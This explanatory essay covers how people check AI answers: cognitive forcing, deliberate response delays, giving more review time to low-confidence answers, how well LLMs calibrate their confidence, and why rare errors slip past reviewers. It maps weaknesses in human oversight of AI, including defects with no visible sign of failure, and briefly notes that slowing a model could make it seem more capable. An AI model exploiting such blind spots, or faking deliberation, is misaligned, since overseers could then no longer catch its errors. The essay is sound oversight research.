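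Efendić and colleagues mainly asked how accurate people thought an algorithm was, while Park and colleagues looked at how well people judged its accuracy. People who trust an AI less can end up with either more or fewer correct answers. Suppose an AI gives 80 right and 20 wrong answers to two-option questions. When it replies quickly, people accept 76 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Rejecting the other 4 wrong answers gives them the correct option, so they score 80. After a delay, they accept 80 answers instead of 92, so they trust the AI less. If those 80 include 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones, they score 84. If they have simply become more suspicious of everything, they might accept 66 right answers and 14 wrong ones, and score 72.

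The participants also experienced the delays differently. In the studies of sales and football, they read descriptions such as "after a long pause" and didn't have to wait. They could use the described slowness as a clue about the algorithm, whereas a real delay would also have given them time to think about its prediction.

Chatbots may benefit from replying more slowly. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used GPT-4o for writing or advice, with replies that began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People rated the replies that began after 2 seconds as less thoughtful and less useful than the slower ones, and often explained the longer delays as the AI thinking. Some became frustrated or doubted the system during long waits. The delay made no clear difference to how people used the chatbot, such as how often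 they sent new requests.

If people take a delay as a sign of careful thought, it could make a wrong answer more convincing. Tan told Washington Square News (2026), New York University's student newspaper, that designers who wanted a model to seem more powerful "could just make it slow". A delay is therefore a risky substitute for a design that gives people something to do. People with nothing to examine after typing a question into a chat may just wait or look at another window.

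### What the extra thought costs

Jessica, the statistics blogger, finds research on cognitive forcing disappointing. If interrupting people is enough to improve their decisions, she reasons, they can't have been thinking much before, so the finding seems unsurprising. She thinks the harder cases are when people do think but start from mistaken beliefs.

She answers part of this objection herself by suggesting that researchers use a simple interruption as a baseline for judging more elaborate designs. Its effect may be large compared with theirs, so researchers need to know its size. They also need to measure the harm. Buçinca and colleagues' participants lost nearly as much by rejecting good advice as they gained by catching errors, and this loss wasn't obvious in advance, even if the gain was.

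The table compares each design with showing the AI's answer immediately, using four criteria. The first three rows are based partly on the combined results for Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs.

| Design | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Time used | Will people keep using it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer before seeing the AI | Fewer | Probably somewhat more | An extra decision each time | Seems more complex; long-term use unknown |
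| Wait for the AI's answer | Fewer, though the wait's own effect is uncertain | Probably somewhat more | The whole wait, unless people use it to work | Seems more complex; long-term use unknown |
| Ask to see the AI | Fewer on meals; no clear change on faces | Somewhat more | A click, plus any time spent deciding whether to ask | Seems more complex; long-term use unknown |
| See the AI only after a disagreement | More, counting shared mistakes | Fewer | A first answer every time and a second one sometimes | Unknown |
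| An explanation that is easy to check | Fewer on hard mazes | Unclear, but overall accuracy rose on hard mazes | Probably little if an error is obvious | Promising, since people valued easier explanations more |
| A slow reply | Unclear | Unclear | The length of the delay | Depends on whether the delay seems justified |

The last column is mostly guesswork, because a rating at the end of a short experiment doesn't show whether someone would still be using the system a month later. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted by Communications of the ACM, says that consumers usually abandon systems that demand mental effort, while doctors and lawyers may tolerate them when the stakes are high. He may be right, but the article gives no figures on how many people stop using them. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), most participants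 said they would use the fastest system and rejected the slowest. This is closer to evidence of abandonment, but it is still only a stated preference.

Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study preferred using the AI with forcing to working without AI. But outside an experiment, the alternative is often another chatbot that answers immediately. If a company adds a wait to its own system, employees might paste their questions into a different one, which would remove the protection. Mayer (2026), in *Please Don't Turn Me Off*, proposes a system that factors this risk into whether it offers advice.

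Having people answer before they see the AI's answer appears to be the only forcing design that researchers have directly compared, under a deadline, with showing the AI's answer immediately. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment with imaginary aliens, it reduced overreliance among hurried people but slowed them down without clearly improving their scores. Zhi and colleagues tested a related design in essay writing and found that late access to a chatbot did not suit people who had only ten minutes. Shaw and Nave set a deadline for people who could consult a chatbot, but had no group that saw its answers automatically. The experiments on meals, mazes and faces had no deadline.

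A thirty-second wait could greatly reduce the number of correct answers when time is short. Buçinca and colleagues' participants averaged about 35 seconds per question, including time spent on questionnaires. At that pace, someone with 20 minutes could answer about 34 questions and, at 35% accuracy, get 12 right. If the wait added the full thirty seconds to each question, they would answer about 18 and, at 33% accuracy, get 6 right. If half of the wait replaced thinking they would have done anyway, they would answer 24 and get 8 right. A wait on every question would be worthwhile only if it prevented errors that were much more harmful than leaving a question unanswered.

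## Choosing which answers deserve more time

When people wait thirty seconds on every question, they spend much of that time on answers that were right anyway. People short of time could instead move quickly through the answers an AI probably has right and spend longer on the others. Rastogi and colleagues turned this idea into a rule and tested it. The rule works only if there is a way to tell in advance which answers are doubtful, and if people find the errors when they have time to look.

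### A rule for dividing the time

On a question with two possible answers, a person working with an AI can be right in two ways: by agreeing when it is right, or by disagreeing when it is wrong. Rastogi and colleagues therefore write the team's accuracy as

team accuracy = P(agree | AI right) × P(AI right) + [1 − P(agree | AI wrong)] × P(AI wrong)

Extra time can change how often people agree with the AI, but not how often the AI is right. In the first experiment, people rejected 48% of the planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Suppose these rates hold for other AIs, and that people accept 90% of right answers however long they have.

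| | AI right 60% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Team accuracy with 10 seconds | 73.2% | 87.9% |
| Team accuracy with 25 seconds | 80.8% | 88.9% |
| Accuracy from accepting every answer | 60% | 95% |

The extra 15 seconds add 7.6 points with the weaker AI (19 × 0.4) and about 1 point with the stronger one (19 × 0.05). This gain disappears if the extra time also makes people reject nearly 13 more of every hundred right answers from the weaker AI, or just one more of every hundred from the stronger one.

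The same AI can be weak on some questions and strong on others, so Rastogi and colleagues group its answers by how confident it is. They assume that more time never lowers accuracy on low-confidence answers and never raises it on high-confidence ones. They reason that a person with no time takes the AI's answer, and that extra time moves them toward the answer they would have given alone, which raises accuracy where the person is better than the AI and lowers it where the AI is better.

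The rule follows from this assumption. Take a second from a high-confidence answer and give it to a low-confidence one. Neither answer gets less accurate, so keep going until the high-confidence answers have only the minimum time. The others then get

time per low-confidence answer = (average time − share of high-confidence answers × minimum time) / share of low-confidence answers

If answers get 17.5 seconds on average, high-confidence answers get the minimum of 10, and half the answers are low-confidence, each low-confidence answer gets 25 seconds. If only a fifth were low-confidence, each of those would get 47.5 seconds.

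The assumption is stronger than it needs to be. In the table, more time helps slightly even when the AI is 95% accurate, but it helps more on doubtful answers. If each extra second helps less than the one before, the best way to split the time will probably be less extreme than the split the rule gives.

The possible gain is also modest. Suppose a person has 40 answers, half from each column of the table. Compared with spending 10 seconds on every answer, the rule adds 3.8 points of accuracy, while sharing the extra time equally adds about 2.1, assuming the benefit grows linearly with time. The rule therefore gives less than one more right answer in 40 than equal sharing does.

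### Testing the rule on 479 people

In their second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues again asked people to predict whether students would pass a class. They gave the AI only seven of the ten facts about each student, so that people knew something it didn't. Each person judged 40 students, and the AI had high confidence, meaning at least 75%, in its predictions for half of them.

| Group | Seconds per student | Right overall | Right when the AI was wrong with low confidence |
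|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, time set by its confidence | 25 if low, 10 if high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 if low, 10 if high | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Overall accuracy barely differed between groups. No group with the AI was more accurate than the people working alone, though those people had more time on average. The AI alone scored 60%. The published tests imply a standard error of roughly one point for the difference between two groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain as small as the one in the worked example.

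The last column shows a clearer difference. When people had extra time and knew that the AI's confidence was low, they corrected more of its errors than the other AI groups did. The AI was wrong on about ten of the 20 low-confidence students, so the improvement from 37.5% to 43.8% amounts to 0.6 more right answers per person. This improvement can't be attributed to the extra time, because everyone who saw the AI's confidence also had their time divided this way. People who never saw the AI's answer did far better on these students, even compared with people who had the same 25 seconds. Hiding a doubtful answer might therefore prevent more errors than giving people longer to examine it, although they would lose the AI's help when the answer was right.

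The AI's confidence was also a weak guide to whether it was right. It was right on 70% of the students where its confidence was high and, judging by its overall score, about 50% of the others. The rule did at least give more time to answers where people could use it. When the AI was wrong with high confidence, people working alone were right only 29.8% of the time, so they had little to contribute.

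Dividing the time without saying why may have made people less likely to accept the AI's high-confidence answers. People in that group agreed with 84% of them, compared with about 88% in the groups with equal or random time. They also spent longer on the answers they disagreed with. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these people came to distrust the AI because the long time limits always came with its weakest answers, which made it look worse than it was.

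Hurry could explain part of this, since this group had only 10 seconds for every high-confidence answer and the others averaged 17.5. But the group that saw the AI's confidence had the same 10 seconds, and Rastogi and colleagues report that the problem was smaller there. That makes distrust a more likely explanation, though seeing the word "high" beside an answer also gives people a reason to accept it.

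### Whether an AI's confidence points to its errors

The AI in that experiment was a simple statistical model that calculated a probability for each prediction. Chatbot users usually have to rely on how confident the chatbot says it is. Researchers check whether this stated confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They also check whether it discriminates, meaning that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all.

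Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 answers wrong, and a person has time to check 25. The first model states 80% confidence for every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but the person can only choose at random and will reach about five of the errors. The second states 99% for 75 answers and 98% for the other 25, which include 15 of the errors. It is badly overconfident but much more useful, because the person can check the 25 lower-rated answers and reach three times as many errors. For dividing a fixed amount of time, how a model ranks its answers matters more than the exact confidence it states. But a cutoff such as "check everything below 75%" would leave all of the second model's errors unchecked.

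In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of settling open mathematical conjectures before it tried them. Its estimates for the 87 that qualified were much too high, averaging 61.7%, while it settled nine (10.3%). But they were still somewhat useful for ranking the conjectures. In a random pair of one conjecture it settled and one it didn't, the settled one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 17 conjectures with estimates of at least 75% included four of the nine it settled.

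That 71% is a rough figure because there were only nine successes, some of them on related problems. The model was also predicting its success before starting, which is a different task from judging a finished answer.

Results on ordinary questions depend heavily on the model. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier. The models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. A fixed confidence cutoff would therefore send too many easy answers and too few hard ones for checking.

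One of their tests asked models to predict a person's age at death and estimate the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. Claude Haiku 3's confidence averaged 79.8% and hardly changed with the difficulty of the question, so it would have been useless for choosing which answers to check. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons step by step before answering, had an average confidence of 53.4%, close to its 53.8% chance of being right, and was less confident on harder questions.

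ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found a similar spread among 15 somewhat newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, put nearly all of its answers either near 25% or above 80%.

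Even a good confidence score helps only if people can handle the cases where the AI's confidence is low. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Zhang and colleagues showed people an AI's confidence, and people accepted more of its high-confidence answers than its low-confidence ones. Their decisions didn't improve, because people also struggled with the cases that the AI was unsure about. Extra time on those cases would probably have been wasted too.

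The form of the warning also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking a model's uncertainty word by word made people agree with it more, with no sign that they got better at detecting errors. Marking uncertain relations in the text made people click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

### Easy questions that strong models get wrong

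In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that people can choose well for themselves by checking the AI's answers only to questions that look hard. They tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in sets of four close variants.

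The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But on average, they answered all four variants correctly four times each in only 85.8% of the sets. The researchers had kept questions that made at least one earlier model fail, so these error rates are higher than people would see in everyday use, and the kind of error is more informative. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

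People did worst on categories such as logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, where the models were weakest. People who check the answers they would find difficult may therefore check the wrong ones. Checking a count of objects in a picture is a good use of human time, since the typical question took people about a minute.

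Asking the AI again takes the person less time, but it reveals an error only when the answer changes from one try to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the test, got 97.5% of questions right on all four tries and 2.1% wrong on all four, so repeating the question would have exposed few of its mistakes. Asking a different model might not help much either, because models from different companies often failed on the same variant. In one set, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong.

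Wording is another possible clue. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A confident tone is therefore little reassurance, at least on questions like these. The figures don't show whether hedging is a useful warning, because nobody counted how often the same models hedged when they were right.

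### Errors that cost more than others

Rastogi and colleagues' rule treats every error as equally bad, which suits predictions about students better than drug doses. The cost-benefit view of checking suggests a simple extension, which is to give time first to the answers with the largest value of

chance the answer is wrong × improvement in the chance of catching an error × loss from the error

Suppose an extra 15 seconds raises the chance of catching an error by 19 percentage points for any answer. If an answer is 60% likely to be right and an error loses 1 point, the extra time saves an average of 0.4 × 0.19 × 1, or 0.076 points. If an answer is 95% likely to be right and an error loses 20 points, the extra time saves an average of 0.05 × 0.19 × 20, or 0.19 points. The extra time is therefore better spent on the more reliable answer, but a system that flagged only low confidence would direct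 the person to the other one.

The seriousness of an error is sometimes easier to judge than its probability. An invoice shows the size of a payment, and a pharmacist knows which drugs are dangerous in the wrong dose. But even the best-designed flags will miss some errors, so there is a case for also looking at answers without flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for the main US food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, and adding ordinary review of other cases raised that number to 25. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, adding ordinary review still raised the number from 21 to 27, because some types of error never produced a flag.

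### Errors too rare to notice

As an AI gets better, people who check its answers find fewer errors, but research on visual search suggests that they may also miss a larger share of the errors that remain. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a target that appeared in either 50% or 1% of displays. People missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

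Outside the laboratory, too, people miss targets more often when they are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe put the same breast-cancer cases into radiologists' normal work, where cancer is rare, and into a test where half the cases were positive. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the test, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied still rarer targets, using data from millions of searches in a game where players look for illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

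More time may not stop people from missing rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much readier to answer "absent", but they were no worse at telling a target from a distraction. Time limits made no clear difference, though timed tasks may also have been simpler in other ways. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the average is probably too high. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased detection was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. This also increased false alarms.

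Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item made the shift toward "absent" larger. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, where half of a chatbot's answers were wrong, feedback combined with payment helped people resist the wrong ones. Both results make sense if feedback teaches people how common errors are. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, people would learn that there is almost never an error to find.

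When a missed error and a false alarm are equally harmful, it is sensible to lean towards judging that an error is absent, because a checker who suspects everything will reject many right answers. *EduPanel* (2026) reports that experts reviewing an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. At those rates, if an AI were right 95% of the time, experts reviewing 1,000 of its ratings would catch 22 of the 50 errors and make 95 mistaken objections. If the AI were right 60% of the time, they would catch 176 of the 400 errors and make 60 mistaken objections. About a quarter of the ratings in the study contained planted errors, so experts might catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, but also object to fewer correct ratings.

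Someone checking an AI's report can miss a mistake, as someone searching a suitcase can miss a weapon, but they can also read the mistake and believe it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. When people missed these defects, they were often very confident, partly because they had run general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem. An extra minute would have helped them only if they had known what to test.

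Selective checking does have one advantage here, which is that finding errors often should keep people looking for them. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 40 errors, and 25 of these are among the 100 answers with the lowest confidence. A person who examines those 100 closely finds that one in four is wrong. The drawback is that people will probably accept most of the 15 errors in the other 900 answers, where only one in 60 is wrong.

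*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that a lower error rate can still mean more total harm if there is more to review. Suppose developers using AI send a review agency three times as many applications, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. The agency then approves 50% more harmful applications than before. The paper also cites Bastani and Cachon, who show that keeping supervisors vigilant requires higher pay as the AI gets more accurate.

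### Fitting the help to the person or the case

A system can change whether people see an answer, instead of how long they spend on it. Swaroop and colleagues describe a system by Noti and Chen that predicts whether the AI or the person is more likely to be right about a defendant reoffending, and shows the AI's advice only when the prediction favors the AI. People made better decisions overall than when they always saw the advice. Ma and colleagues found something similar for predictions of income. This approach suits the errors in Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment, where people did best if they never saw the AI's answer. It also takes no extra time, but the system has to predict the person's accuracy as well as the AI's.

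A system could also adapt to the person. Swaroop and colleagues propose slowing down only the people who tend to accept bad advice, since answering before seeing the AI's advice seemed to help them most. They didn't test such a system. It would have to identify these people from their behaviour early in the session, because personality questions did not predict well who they were.

To use that behaviour, the system needs a record of which of its answers were wrong. If it could detect those errors at the time, it could simply correct them, so it would have to wait for the results of earlier decisions or plant some errors deliberately. Planted errors would also stop mistakes from becoming too rare, but too many can damage trust in the AI, so Rastogi and colleagues limited them in their first experiment.

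Better displays might make each check faster. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review the work of AI agents. One display listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. The display could still be worthwhile if they spent the saved time on other doubtful answers.

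When only some answers come with a pause or a warning, people may assume the others are safe and accept confident errors more readily than if every answer looked the same. Pausing on a few randomly chosen unflagged answers would make the absence of a pause less reassuring and show how many errors the flags miss.
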